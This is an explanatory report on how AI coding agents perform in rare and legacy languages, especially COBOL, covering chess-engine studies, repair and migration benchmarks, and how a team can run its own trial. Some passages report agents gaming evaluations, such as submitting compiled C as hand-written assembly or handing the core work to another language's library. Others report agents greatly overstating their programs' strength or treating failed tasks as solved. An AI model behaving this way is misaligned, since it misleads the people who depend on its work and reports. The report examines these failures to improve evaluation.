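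Both programs had far better descriptions than most teams can supply. In a third experiment, Luu asked agents to implement a board game, Guards of Atlantis 2, whose printed rules are ambiguous and sometimes misleading. One card lets a player repeat an attack on "a different enemy hero". Read literally, the wording requires the first target to have been a hero too, but the designer didn't intend that. The agents also had an unofficial list of questions and answers, comments from players and a book of opening moves.

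The agents scored approximately zero in every language. None understood the rules well enough for its command of the language to matter. Many business systems are closer to this game than to zstd, because their written rules leave out exceptions that staff know. A team building such a system may gain more from clarifying the requirements than from changing the language.

### Chess engines in 17 languages

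In the experiment with the widest range of languages, Acher and Jézéquel had agents build chess engines (*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, 2026). A chess engine has to represent the board, generate every legal move, search ahead and judge the resulting positions, which usually takes 500 to 5,000 lines of code.

Between February and April 2026, Acher used Claude Code and Codex to build 34 engines. Twenty-nine were ordinary from-scratch projects, in 17 languages ranging from Python and Rust to COBOL, APL and Brainfuck, which deliberately has only eight commands. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

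Most sessions began with a short request for an engine in the chosen language. Acher installed missing tools, passed on error messages and asked for stronger play, but did not suggest algorithms or data structures. Acher sent 374 follow-up prompts across the 24 engines with usable records.

At least one attempt in each of the 17 languages produced a working engine, but this is weak evidence of how often a single attempt would succeed. Acher set no fixed budget and continued each session until the engine played complete games or stopped improving. Most of the rare languages had only one or two sessions. Another attempt, in the new language Mojo, produced an engine that played legally but very weakly, and Acher counts it separately.

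The result partly addresses the worry about memorized programs. Acher and Jézéquel searched for earlier open-source engines of comparable scope and found none in APL, Icon or Lean 4, and only small hobby projects in COBOL. The agents therefore could not have copied such an engine in those languages. They could still rely on a familiar design, because chess programmers have published detailed accounts of every standard component. The agents used much the same design in each language and adapted it to the language's features.

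In COBOL, for instance, the agents stored the board in nested tables of characters and kept moves in fixed-size lists. Engines in mainstream languages often use bitboards instead, 64-bit numbers in which each bit stands for a square, so that one operation can update many squares at once. Translating C into COBOL line by line would have been difficult, so the agents' choice of a conventional COBOL layout is good evidence that they had some command of the language.

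### Separating the language from the engine

To compare the engines, Acher and Jézéquel played each one against the same five opponents and rated it on the Elo scale used in chess. A 100-point advantage means winning about two games in three, and a 400-point advantage about ten in eleven. For engines too weak to rate this way, the researchers also used games between the engines.

The table covers 11 of the languages. It shows the strongest from-scratch engine with a recorded cost in each language, plus a second engine in COBOL. Icon is an older text-processing language, and Lean 4 and Rocq are mainly tools for writing proofs that a computer can check.

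| Language | Agent | Elo rating | Prompts | Standardized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Claude Code | 2096 ± 132 | 3 | $2 |
| Rust | Claude Code | 1989 ± 105 | 55 | $103 |
| Ruby | Claude Code | 1753 ± 55 | 46 | $48 |
| C++ | Codex | 1709 ± 111 | 16 | $114 |
| Python | Codex | 1616 ± 55 | 10 | $40 |
| Rocq | Claude Code | 1499 ± 171 | 4 | $1 |
| C | Codex | 1402 ± 73 | 4 | $22 |
| COBOL | Codex | 1365 ± 80 | 24 | $474 |
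| COBOL | Claude Code | 1274 ± 85 | 46 | $182 |
| Lean 4 | Codex | 1271 ± 75 | 21 | $175 |
| Icon | Codex | 1168 ± 88 | 6 | $27 |
| APL | Codex | 686 ± 205 | 26 | $156 |

Only Java and Rust engines rated above 1900. Below that, ratings don't closely follow the amount of public code in a language. C has an enormous amount, but its two engines rated 1440 and 1402, not far above the 1365 of the best COBOL engine built from scratch. Two Java engines were almost 600 points apart. Differences between sessions in one language can be as large as differences between languages, so one engine per language is not enough to separate the effect of the language from variation between sessions.

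The ratings also mix correctness with speed, because a faster engine can look further ahead in the time allowed. The fastest C engine examined about 4.2 million positions per second, compared with 20,000 in Ruby. Speed alone doesn't determine the rating, though, since the best Ruby engine was rated more than 300 points above both C engines.

Acher and Jézéquel came closest to isolating the effect of the language when they had Codex translate the strongest Java engine into Rust and COBOL. The Rust version had an Elo rating of 1922 and the COBOL version 1404, so the Rust version should score about 95% in a match between them. The researchers attribute the gap to COBOL's slower execution, but Codex made only one translation into each language, so a poorer COBOL translation could also have contributed.

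The meaning of a low chess rating depends on the software a team is building. A COBOL program that calculates interest correctly but more slowly than a Rust program may be acceptable for an overnight job, but the same difference in speed could rule out a program that approves card payments while customers wait. A chess rating doesn't show whether a program would be fast enough for either job, so a team has to test speed separately.

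The agents were better at checking correctness than at measuring quality. Without being asked, they typically ran a test called perft by the second prompt of a session. Perft counts every sequence of legal moves to a fixed depth and compares the total with a published value, which is the same whatever programming language is used. From the starting position there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three. A mistake in coding a rule will often produce a wrong count.

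Agents that estimated their engines' playing strength usually overestimated it by hundreds of points. Codex rated its assembly engine at 2481, but the engine scored 1403 in the outside tests. One COBOL estimate was 1630, against a measured 1274. The problem isn't limited to rare languages, since one C engine had an estimate of 1997 and a measured rating of 1440. Agents played too few games, often 10 to 30 per opponent, and gave the engines very little time per move.

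This affected development as well as the final claim, because the agents used the same estimates to decide whether a change had helped and when to stop. The agent in the Rocq session was more careful, playing 100 games at each of three levels. Its estimate differed by one point from the rating in the table, although the researchers' second rating method put the engine lower, at 1315.

### How much more a rare language costs

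Acher and Jézéquel converted each session's tokens into dollars at one fixed rate so that discounts from Anthropic and OpenAI would not distort the comparison. Engines in mainstream languages cost between about $2 and $115, with medians of around $40 and seven prompts. Engines in COBOL and Brainfuck cost roughly $60 to $480 and took about 25 to 50 prompts. In the harder groups of languages, more than 40% of prompts were about debugging.

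*Do Programming Languages Still Matter?*, a guide to the study for Codex users, puts the cost of exotic languages at 5 to 15 times the mainstream level. The study's cost records fit the lower end better. The four from-scratch engines in COBOL and Brainfuck have a median cost of $208, about five times the mainstream median. Their costs range from 1.4 times that mainstream median for an engine in Brainfuck to almost 12 times for one in COBOL.

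A language's rarity alone doesn't predict the cost. The Icon engine cost $27 and one TeX engine cost $8, both less than the mainstream median. Translating the Java engine into Rust cost more ($472) than translating it into COBOL ($344). Sessions also ended at different levels of quality, so a high cost may reflect how long Acher kept asking for improvements. Seven engines have no cost record.

The standardized costs are useful for comparison but not for setting a budget. At Anthropic's list prices, the Claude Code session in COBOL would have cost $518, almost three times its standardized cost. Neither figure includes the time of the person who wrote 46 prompts and read the results. The fivefold difference suggests that a team relying on its experience with Python projects may budget far too little. A trial would give a better estimate.

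### Programs that avoid the chosen language

A working program doesn't prove that a model can use a language if another language or an existing library does the difficult part. When Acher asked Codex for a chess engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, early drafts used a Python chess library for the rules and moves, and CSS only displayed the board. Codex's first engine in Rust used an existing Rust library for the board and legal moves, so Codex had written only the search and evaluation.

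The Rust shortcut was a problem because the experiment was supposed to measure what the agent could write. In many real projects it would be good practice, because a mature library is usually safer than new code. A team may likewise welcome a standard library but reject a COBOL program that passes its calculations to Python, because its COBOL staff couldn't maintain the result.

A version of this problem hid almost all of the language's effect in an early setup of Luu's zstd experiment. Agents that were supposed to write assembly wrote C instead, compiled it and submitted the compiler's output, so assembly scored about as well as other languages. After Luu corrected the setup, assembly was among the weakest.

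Stating the restriction can help. In one Brainfuck session, Acher asked whether the chess decisions could stay in Python, and Claude Code argued for keeping them in Brainfuck even though this would take more resources. The agent still wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. The instructions should therefore specify which languages and libraries the finished program may use, and whether the agent may use another language to generate code.

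### Whether the choice of language still matters

These results bear on a disagreement about how much the choice of language matters in a new project. Ronacher (2026), in *Fast and Hard Code*, argues that language models have made it matter much less, because programmers no longer have to learn a language before using it, and an agent can seemingly rewrite the program in another language if they regret the choice. Ronacher cites Cloudflare's Git service and Vercel's coding agent fx, both of which use Zig, a demanding language for fast, compact software.

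Luu concludes more cautiously that a mainstream language is probably a better choice for an ordinary user than an obscure one said to save tokens by being concise. Luu considers the evidence for choosing a popular language weak and warns against drawing strong conclusions about any particular language.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Ronacher is mainly describing the effort a person needs to work in a language, which agents have greatly reduced, while Luu is comparing what an agent delivers in different languages. A programmer may now be able to start a Zig project without months of study and still get a worse or more expensive program than the same agent would have written in Python.

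The chess study supports Ronacher's claim that agents can produce working software in an unfamiliar language, because they did so in all 17 languages. GPT-6 Astra's average on MultiLangBench also supports the claim. Ronacher's own examples are less informative because they are products that companies chose to release, and nobody has counted the similar projects that failed. Ronacher also draws on Rust and Zig, which attract many expert programmers, rather than on a language such as COBOL.

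Luu's zstd and Pandoc results and the cost of the COBOL chess engines support the case for mainstream languages. But those experiments used models that newer ones far outperform. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on MultiLangBench and newer models reach 87%, so part of the penalty Luu measured has probably disappeared. Rerunning the zstd and Pandoc tasks with GPT-6 Astra would show how much remains.

Final scores can also hide how much work an agent needed to reach them. In February 2026, Ronacher noted that agents are influenced by all the code they have seen, and suggested judging how well they cope with a language partly by how many changes they make to files. An agent may produce a correct program in each of two languages but need five times as many corrections in one. Those corrections cost money and give the agent more chances to settle on a poor solution.

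A team that is free to choose should still start with a mainstream language, unless a rarer one offers something the project needs, such as Zig's small programs. If a bank must keep using COBOL because it has millions of lines of it, an agent can probably build a working new component in that language. But the work may cost several times as much as in Python, and the agent is likely to overestimate the component's quality.

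## Judging from tests on existing code: repairs and migrations

A bank's staff can write down what a new COBOL component should do, but they often can't do that for a program that has run for thirty years. Other programs, reports and people have come to depend on its behavior, including details nobody intended. OpenAI notes that a bug fix and a move to another language both have to preserve the behavior the system relies on. An agent making either change has to work out much of that behavior from the code.

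### Rules that exist only in the code

One missing condition can turn a correct payment rule into an expensive mistake. TechChannel, a trade publication for users of IBM systems, describes how Claude extracted business rules from a COBOL program that calculates payments on claims. One formula sits inside two conditions:

```cobol
IF BILL-UNITS2 > 0
   IF BILL-UNITS2 < 32
      COMPUTE WRK-PAY-RATE2 ...
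```

Claude's description kept the limit of 32 units but left out the requirement that there be more than zero. A new program built from that description would overpay every claim with no units. Eleven of the extracted rules were missing conditions. Claude also misattributed seven rules, and in one run it dated a feature to fiscal year 2016 that was added in 2019. A developer who relied on that date would look in the wrong part of the code.

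Changes also spread across files. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) describes a task involving a COBOL application that calculates charges for the use of railroad cars. The agent has to repair four modules, write a fifth and produce three output files whose records are exactly 52 or 44 bytes long. Some numbers are in packed decimal, which fits two digits into most bytes. If one field is a byte short, the next program in the chain may reject the file or read every later field from the wrong position.

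### The languages that repository benchmarks cover

The main repository-level benchmarks contain no code in low-resource languages such as COBOL, Fortran, Racket or Gleam. The standard one, SWE-bench, uses 500 issues that people reported in Python projects on GitHub. Its multilingual edition, created partly because agents had come to depend on tools made for Python, covers C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. ByteDance's Multi-SWE-bench covers the same languages except PHP and Ruby, and Amazon's SWE-PolyBench covers Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python.

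Their scores are therefore not direct evidence of how well models work in a rare language. Tchourakov and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the leading models scored above 70% on the 500 Python issues. Success rates on the newer SWE-Nexus were much lower, but they don't predict performance in COBOL any better.

Benchmarks that mention migration or COBOL can be narrower than they sound. Amazon Science's MigrationBench tests upgrades of Java projects to a newer version of Java. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks, includes one called "cobol-modernization". GPT-5.5 solved it in all five attempts, but one task isn't enough to judge how well a model handles COBOL in general.

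### Unfamiliar code in ordinary languages

Real-SWE gives some idea of how hard it is to work on existing business code without the added difficulty of a rare language. Specific Labs made its ten tasks from private code licensed from companies and written in common languages such as TypeScript, Python and Go. Eight pairings of model and harness attempted each task eight times, for 640 runs.

The best pairing, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 27 of 80, and GPT-5.6 Sol 13 of 80. The four-run gap between the top two is too small to rank them.

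In one of the tasks, a company's invoices all omit tax. Some businesses on the company's platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem and still issue the invoice. After payment, it must file the sale with the same service. An agent could get most invoices right and still charge tax to every exempt customer.

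Specific Labs keeps its instructions short, so the agent has to find the details in the code and the surrounding tools. Because the code is private, a model can't have memorized the solutions. But the tasks may also be harder than the public ones, so the gap between 38.8% and the scores above 70% on SWE-bench can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

Progress also looks slower on existing code than on new programs. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average on MultiLangBench rose from 27% to 87%, while the Real-SWE score rose from 16% to 34%. Part of the difference comes from MultiLangBench's more lenient scoring. Even so, a model that has become good at building a well-documented database engine may not have become equally good at changing an undocumented billing system. If that system is in COBOL, the language adds a difficulty that Real-SWE doesn't test.

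### Repairs in COBOL, Fortran and other old languages

Legacy-Bench fills part of this gap. Its publisher, Factory, sells a coding agent called Droid. The benchmark has hundreds of tasks, of which 46% are in COBOL and 32% in Java 7, an old version of a high-resource language. The rest are in BASIC, Fortran, assembly and C89, an early standard version of C. Agents repair programs, add functions or migrate code to another language, and hidden tests grade the result.

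In April 2026, 12 pairings of model and agent scored between 16.9% and 42.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex did best overall and also in COBOL, where it solved 34.8% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 matched it in Java 7, where both solved 54.2%, but solved only 18.1% in COBOL. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the kinds of failure are more likely to recur.

Agents did best at repairing Java 7 code, where a failing program usually stops and prints the location of the fault. They did worst at repairing COBOL, where a program with a wrong field definition or deduction still compiles, runs and prints believable figures. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125. The error carried into the totals, but the program still passed 24 of its 29 tests.

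In 97% of the failures, the agent treated the task as solved. Common faults were wrong calculations, unhandled edge cases and wrong output formats, such as an integer where the next system expected a fixed number of decimal places.

Repairs succeeded about twice as often as new functions, and new functions about twice as often as migrations. Tchourakov and colleagues describe agents' ability to repair and extend COBOL as near zero, which is hard to reconcile with a 34.8% score in COBOL unless they mean the weaker pairings. Of the 44 tasks that no pairing solved, 31 were in COBOL, which is a clearer sign that the language was unusually hard for the agents.

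The COBOL tasks ran on GnuCOBOL and only approximated mainframe features such as job submission and transaction processing. A bank's environment would probably give an agent less feedback than the benchmark did.

### OpenAI's test of moving programs out of COBOL

Six months later, OpenAI published a far higher score for migration. The models had to move COBOL applications to C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust without changing how the applications behaved, according to *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* (Miranda, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6% of the migrations at low reasoning effort and in 97.9% when it could work more exhaustively.

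Hidden tests compare the observable output of the old and new programs byte by byte, and a migration counts only if every test passes. A missing space at the end of one line would fail it. The 97.9% is therefore a rate of full passes, unlike the MultiLangBench averages.

The more exhaustive effort setting cut the share of failed migrations from 13.4% to 2.1%. A team that compares models only at their lowest effort setting could reject one that would succeed at a higher setting.

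Even at a failure rate of 2.1%, a bank that migrated 500 programs like those in the test should expect about ten to fail at least one test. The tests would miss faults that appear only on inputs they don't cover.

The result is more relevant to a team the more closely its programs resemble OpenAI's in length, file handling, and use of databases and terminals. A high score on short programs that read one file and write another would be weak evidence of how well a model would handle a system of hundreds of connected modules.

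### Vals AI's migration benchmark

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) appears to contradict OpenAI's result. On version 1.0, the best of 79 models averaged 69.83%, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 65.12%.

The benchmark has two parts. In the first, the model has to rewrite 30 open-source command-line programs, each written in one of Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, in the other four languages. This gives 120 migrations, each graded by between 100 and 400 hidden tests. In the second, the model has to move ten COBOL projects to Java. Some are open-source programs, and others are synthetic business systems that Vals AI built to test file formats, batch jobs, terminal screens and stored data.

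The model works offline with the original program and submits a replacement and instructions for building it. A separate checker gives a score of zero to any submission that wraps the original program, contains prepared answers or leaves the code in its old language. This blocks the kind of shortcut that agents took in the chess and zstd experiments.

The overall score counts all 40 source programs equally, so the COBOL score can be calculated from the two published averages. It is four times the overall score minus three times the command-line score, which for GPT-6.1 Sol gives 4 × 65.12 − 3 × 63.5, or 70.0%. Rounding in the published averages could shift this result by about 0.2 points.

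| Model | Overall | Command-line programs | COBOL to Java (calculated) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 70% | $46.40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.2% | 67.6% | 70% | $57.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7% | 67.5% | 68% | $44.36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.1% | 63.5% | 70% | $6.51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.1% | 60.1% | 40% | $112.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9% | 47.2% | 70% | $24.54 |
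| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 36.9% | 70% | $6.44 |

In COBOL, 11 of the 15 highest-ranked models score within about 0.1 points of 70%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 are 33 points apart on the command-line programs but score about the same in COBOL.

With ten projects, the simplest explanation is that these models passed every test on seven and scored zero on the same three. Claude Fable 5's 40% and Claude Fable 5.1's 60% also fit a pattern of passing either all of a project's tests or none. If so many different models failed the same three projects, those projects could contain a requirement that all the models miss, or their tests could be faulty. Vals AI has since replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1, which has revised test suites and uses a different harness, Pi. The revision is a good reason to use the newer scores when choosing a model, though it doesn't prove that the old COBOL tests were faulty.

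On the 120 command-line migrations, GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the hidden tests in 89 and at least 65% in 78, but it did not pass every test in any of them. Vals AI reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to reproduce any of the programs completely, which it did in 6 migrations. Vals AI may have written this before it had results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, because the accompanying analysis still describes GPT-6 Astra as the leader.

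Claude Fable 5 had six full passes, but its average score was seven points lower than GPT-6 Astra's. A team that can repair a nearly complete program may prefer the model with the higher average, but the number of full passes matters more to a team that needs an exact replacement.

Price is an even weaker guide to quality. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a seventh as much per task as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and scored less than five points lower overall. A company with hundreds of programs to migrate could pay for a good deal of testing with the savings.

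Vals AI also has a reviewer rate the command-line programs for readability, documentation, file structure and natural use of the new language. The models that passed the most tests did not always get the best ratings. Companies usually migrate from COBOL so that more people can maintain the software, but a Java program that gives the right answers and keeps COBOL's structure and variable names may still need someone who understands COBOL.

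### Why the results are so far apart

The difference in scoring makes the gap between the tests harder to explain. OpenAI's all-or-nothing measure should produce lower scores than Vals AI's average, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9% on OpenAI's test and 65.1% on Vals AI's.

Much of the gap between the two benchmarks exists because three-quarters of the Vals AI score has nothing to do with COBOL. On the COBOL projects alone, GPT-6.1 Sol appears to have succeeded completely on seven and failed completely on three. If faulty tests caused those three failures, the two benchmarks agree closely. If the tests are sound, GPT-6.1 Sol can't yet migrate some kind of COBOL program, and a team would want to know what the three projects have in common.

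The command-line programs may also be harder to reproduce exactly. Such a tool can have dozens of interacting options and an error message for each kind of bad input. A typical COBOL batch program reads records in one fixed layout and writes them in another. Its calculations may be intricate, but it has fewer kinds of output to match.

Project size alone could account for a large difference in results. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which also hides its tests from the agents, tested four leading agent configurations on projects of different sizes. The average pass rate was 91.3% on projects under 10,000 lines and 15.3% on those over 50,000. Newer models may have moved that decline to larger projects, but few would expect it to have disappeared. So OpenAI's 97.9% and a poor result on a 50,000-line system could both be accurate.

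The number of tests also affects the full-pass rate. If a migrated program has a 99.5% chance of passing any one test, and the tests are independent, it will pass all of 10 tests 95% of the time but all of 200 tests only 37% of the time. A full-pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tests each program had to pass.

The two organizations also had different roles. OpenAI trained its models to write and migrate code in these languages and then wrote the test, so the test may resemble the training tasks. Vals AI evaluated models from many companies under common conditions, which may have suited some models better than others. Nobody has published results for both sets of programs using the same harness, effort setting and scoring, so it is unknown how much each cause contributed.

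Until someone does, which result is more relevant depends on a team's own software. OpenAI's score is the better guide for self-contained programs with predictable output. The command-line results from Vals AI are more realistic for a large application with many commands and options, even though none of the programs tested is in COBOL.

### Reading COBOL and writing Java

Both migration tests require a model to read COBOL and write a widely used language, so neither shows how well it would write COBOL. A bank that intends to keep its COBOL system needs a model that can write COBOL, and people can easily mistake skill at translating from COBOL for that ability.

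OpenAI's own figures suggest that the two differ. Miranda reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 72.1% of the MultiLangBench tests when it built its database engine in COBOL, up from 10.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Fortran it passed 83.5%. Those are big improvements, but the COBOL score is still 15 points below the model's average across all 20 languages. These scores can't be compared directly with the 97.9% for migration, because the tasks and scoring differ too much. Still, a model that migrates programs out of COBOL almost without error may fail more than a quarter of the tests when it writes a large program in the language.

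Fortran showed the same pattern in Legacy-Bench. Agents moved Fortran programs to C++ far more successfully than they wrote new Fortran. Tchourakov and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a migration depends on the target language, not the source. Their results only partly support this, because agents rarely succeeded in moving COBOL to C++. The target language was the same as in the successful Fortran migrations, so something about COBOL itself must have mattered.

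Arithmetic is one likely cause. COBOL programs usually hold money as decimal numbers with a fixed number of places, and they cut off extra digits unless the programmer specifies rounding. If a program divides $10.00 by three and stores the result in a field with two decimal places, it gets $3.33, and three such payments add up to $9.99. A Java version that keeps the unrounded result gets a total of $10.00, which doesn't match the ledger even though it looks more sensible. To reproduce the old behavior, a model has to account for the field's definition, which may be hundreds of lines away from the division.

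The choice among common target languages matters much less. Across all 79 models, average pass rates in Vals AI's command-line tests ranged only from 21.9% for Rust to 23.1% for Java. An individual model's scores can still differ widely between languages, as with Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 76.6% in Java and 55.6% in Rust.

Models could read COBOL fairly well even before the current generation. In LegacyCodeBench, a set of 200 real COBOL programs described by Kalmantic, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90% and GPT-4o 86%, and the hardest programs lowered scores by at most nine points. These high averages don't rule out errors like the missing condition in the claims program, because a description can cover nearly everything a program does and still omit the one line that prevents overpayment.

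### Migrations outside the laboratory

Most detailed accounts of real projects come from companies that sell migration tools or services. These companies have a reason to publish successes, so a shortage of reported failures isn't evidence that failures are rare.

Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026) describes a completed migration of 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The program simulates underground reservoirs. Like many old systems, it had no test suite, so Mistral's team built software to check that the old and new versions produced matching numbers. It also had no central documentation, so the team used agents to document the code. People supervised the agents' work during the migration. The project shows that a large scientific program can be migrated this way, but it is weak evidence that agents could do the work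 unsupervised.

In government, the best-documented use is reading existing code. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) describes how its coding assistant, Bob, documented mainframe jobs at APIS IT, which runs digital services for the Croatian state. The jobs dated from the early 1990s and were written in PL/I, a business and scientific language, and JCL, which controls how mainframe jobs run. IBM reports that documentation was ten times faster and that operators verified it as 100% accurate. This helps an organization that has lost its original programmers, but it doesn't show that Bob could write replacements for those mainframe jobs. The service that APIS IT needed to migrate ran on .NET, a mainstream Microsoft platform.

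Microsoft (2025) was more open about the limits of an earlier attempt, reporting that its COBOL migration agents reached only the third level of the challenge its engineers were working through. The engineers considered better ways to divide the source code and supply the relevant parts to the model, as well as a stronger planning agent. They also found that tests were crucial for checking the agents' output. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, so the old limit no longer applies directly, but tests are still needed.

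Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, studied three COBOL programs of 430 to 4,114 lines, including an internal one that resembles production code. The Java versions matched the originals in every accepted test. On the internal program, the tests covered 91.9% of the branches, the paths a program can take at each decision point. The match is good evidence that the Java version behaves correctly on those branches, but the tests provide no evidence about the remaining 8%, which are likely to include rarely used business rules.

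The type of system may matter as much as its language. Cognition (2026), which sells coding agents, estimates that 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations involve batch work such as reports and settlements. These jobs take structured files and produce predictable output, so an agent can rewrite one, run it on old inputs and keep correcting it until its output matches the original's. Live transaction systems are much harder because their rules depend on the program and on decades of data in a shared database. A team may also have no safe copy to test against. In April 2026, Cognition considered autonomous migration of such systems out of reach.

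That judgment deserves some weight because it runs against the company's commercial interest, although the models have improved since. A bank could therefore start with an overnight settlement job for which it has kept years of inputs and outputs. An agent can help staff read and trace the code of the system that approves card payments, but none of these results would justify letting it migrate that system on its own.

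## Running a trial in one's own language

No public benchmark uses a particular bank's COBOL compiler, file formats and backlog of changes. The bank can run its own trial by giving an agent a sample of real tasks and grading the results with tests the agent can't see. The trial has to separate the effect of the language from task difficulty, luck and faults in the tests.

### Tasks and hidden tests

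The tasks should match the intended work in size as well as kind. If a team mostly changes a settlement system of 200 modules, a trial of short new programs tests the wrong skill. Changes the team completed in the past year are a good source of tasks because each already has an accepted solution. The team should pick from them at random so that nobody can favor changes that look suitable for an agent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that running more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

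Other people's tasks can be a poor substitute for one's own. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu examines DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got different results on 79 of them. Only four of those 79 were in Rust, a language Luu often uses agents for, and at most one of the four resembled Luu's work.

The team should write the hidden tests before any agent runs, because someone who has already seen the agent's program may accept the agent's interpretation of an ambiguous request. If the task is a change the team has already made, the accepted version of the program can supply the expected outputs. The team should check that this version passes every test and that a deliberately wrong program fails. The agent should not be able to read or change the tests, but the team should tell it that they exist, because doing so improved hidden-test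 scores in Luu's Pandoc experiment.

Private code greatly reduces the risk of contamination, but the agent may still find the solution in the project's version history or in another folder. Each attempt should therefore start from a fresh copy of the code as it stood before the change, and the agent should have no internet access. If the project is public, the team should choose changes made after the model's training cutoff. Keeping some tasks in reserve also helps, because a team that rewrites its instructions until the agent does well on the first set needs unused tasks to check whether those instructions work in general.

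### Fixed conditions

A trial measures a model, a harness and their settings together, so the team should record all of them and keep them constant. These include the exact versions, instructions, compiler, effort setting and limits on time and money.

Effort settings can make a comparison between models unfair. Luu notes that the headline results of another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, used the "max" setting for Anthropic's models and "xhigh" for OpenAI's. Even settings with similar names may involve very different amounts of work, so comparing models at a similar cost per attempt is fairer than matching the names.

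Under a tight limit on turns or time, a model that only needs longer to solve problems in a language can appear unable to solve them. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave agents 40 turns and ten minutes for each programming-contest problem. One model, Qwen3.6, typically reached its first correct solution after one turn in Python and six in OCaml, a functional language with much less public code. A limit of five turns would have made the model look far less accurate in OCaml than it was. A trial should use the limits the team would accept in real work.

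The team also has to decide in advance how to count crashes. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) treats system errors as failed attempts. That suits a team that wants to know how often it will get working software. Counting crashes separately is still useful, because a failed connection to the model isn't evidence of how well the model writes COBOL.

### Python as a control

If an agent fails 8 of 20 tasks in COBOL, the cause could be COBOL or the tasks themselves. Running the same tasks in Python, with the same model and limits, helps separate the two causes. Tests that compare output files can grade both versions. A hypothetical trial of 20 tasks might come out like this.

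| Python | COBOL | Tasks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 11 | The agent can handle both the task and the language |
| Pass | Fail | 6 | COBOL or its tools caused the failure |
| Fail | Fail | 2 | The task is hard, the request is unclear or a test is faulty |
| Fail | Pass | 1 | Chance, or a fault in the Python version of the task |

Documentation, examples or a better compiler setup might help with the six tasks that failed only in COBOL, but are unlikely to help with the two that failed in both languages. For those two, the team should first reread the request and the tests.

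The agent passed 17 tasks in Python and 12 in COBOL, a gap of 25 percentage points, but chance could explain the difference. Seven tasks had different results in the two languages, and six of those favored Python. If the language made no difference, each of the seven would be equally likely to favor either language, and a split at least that uneven would happen 12.5% of the time.

Using the same tasks in both languages is essential because tasks vary so much. Wu and colleagues ran five models on 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. After allowing for language, the choice of problem accounted for 73% to 97% of the remaining variation in token use, depending on the model. Someone who used different problems in each language could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the language.

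The study also shows why a control should record token use. Accuracy was similar across the languages, except that one model did much worse in OCaml. On the same problems, though, every model used 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python. A trial that recorded only passes and failures would have missed most of OCaml's disadvantage. Luu objects that the problems were small and that the agents could see all the tests, so the disadvantage on a large program could be quite different.

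A Python control is easy to set up for a new component but harder for a change to an existing system, which has no Python version. The team could rewrite a few small modules in Python, check that they produce the same output as the originals, and request the same change in both. The Python result may be too high if the model has seen similar public code. Some of the agents Wu and colleagues studied wrote a Python prototype before attempting the less familiar language, so the team has to decide whether to allow this in the trial.

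### Repeated attempts

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation with 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a 500-issue subset of SWE-bench. They ran each setup ten times, and its best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results still varied when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. Newer systems have overtaken the open models they tested, so the exact figures may not apply today.

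A smaller trial is much noisier. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks corresponds to about 7.5 points over 20 similar tasks. A single run of 20 tasks therefore can't distinguish two models whose true success rates are five points apart.

Repeated attempts make it possible to answer two different questions about a task. Suppose an agent makes n attempts and c of them pass every hidden test. The estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

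1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and the estimated chance that all k succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The first formula is one minus the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. The second is the share that contain only successes.

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three of the attempts. Only two attempts failed, so every group of three includes a success and the first estimate is 100%. All three attempts succeed in 56 of the groups, so the second estimate is 56/120, or about 47%.

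The 100% figure is useful to a team that can run the agent three times and recognize a correct result, but the 47% figure matters more if the team will accept whatever the agent delivers, for instance on three equally difficult changes in one release. The gap can be large in practice. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one setup solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five.

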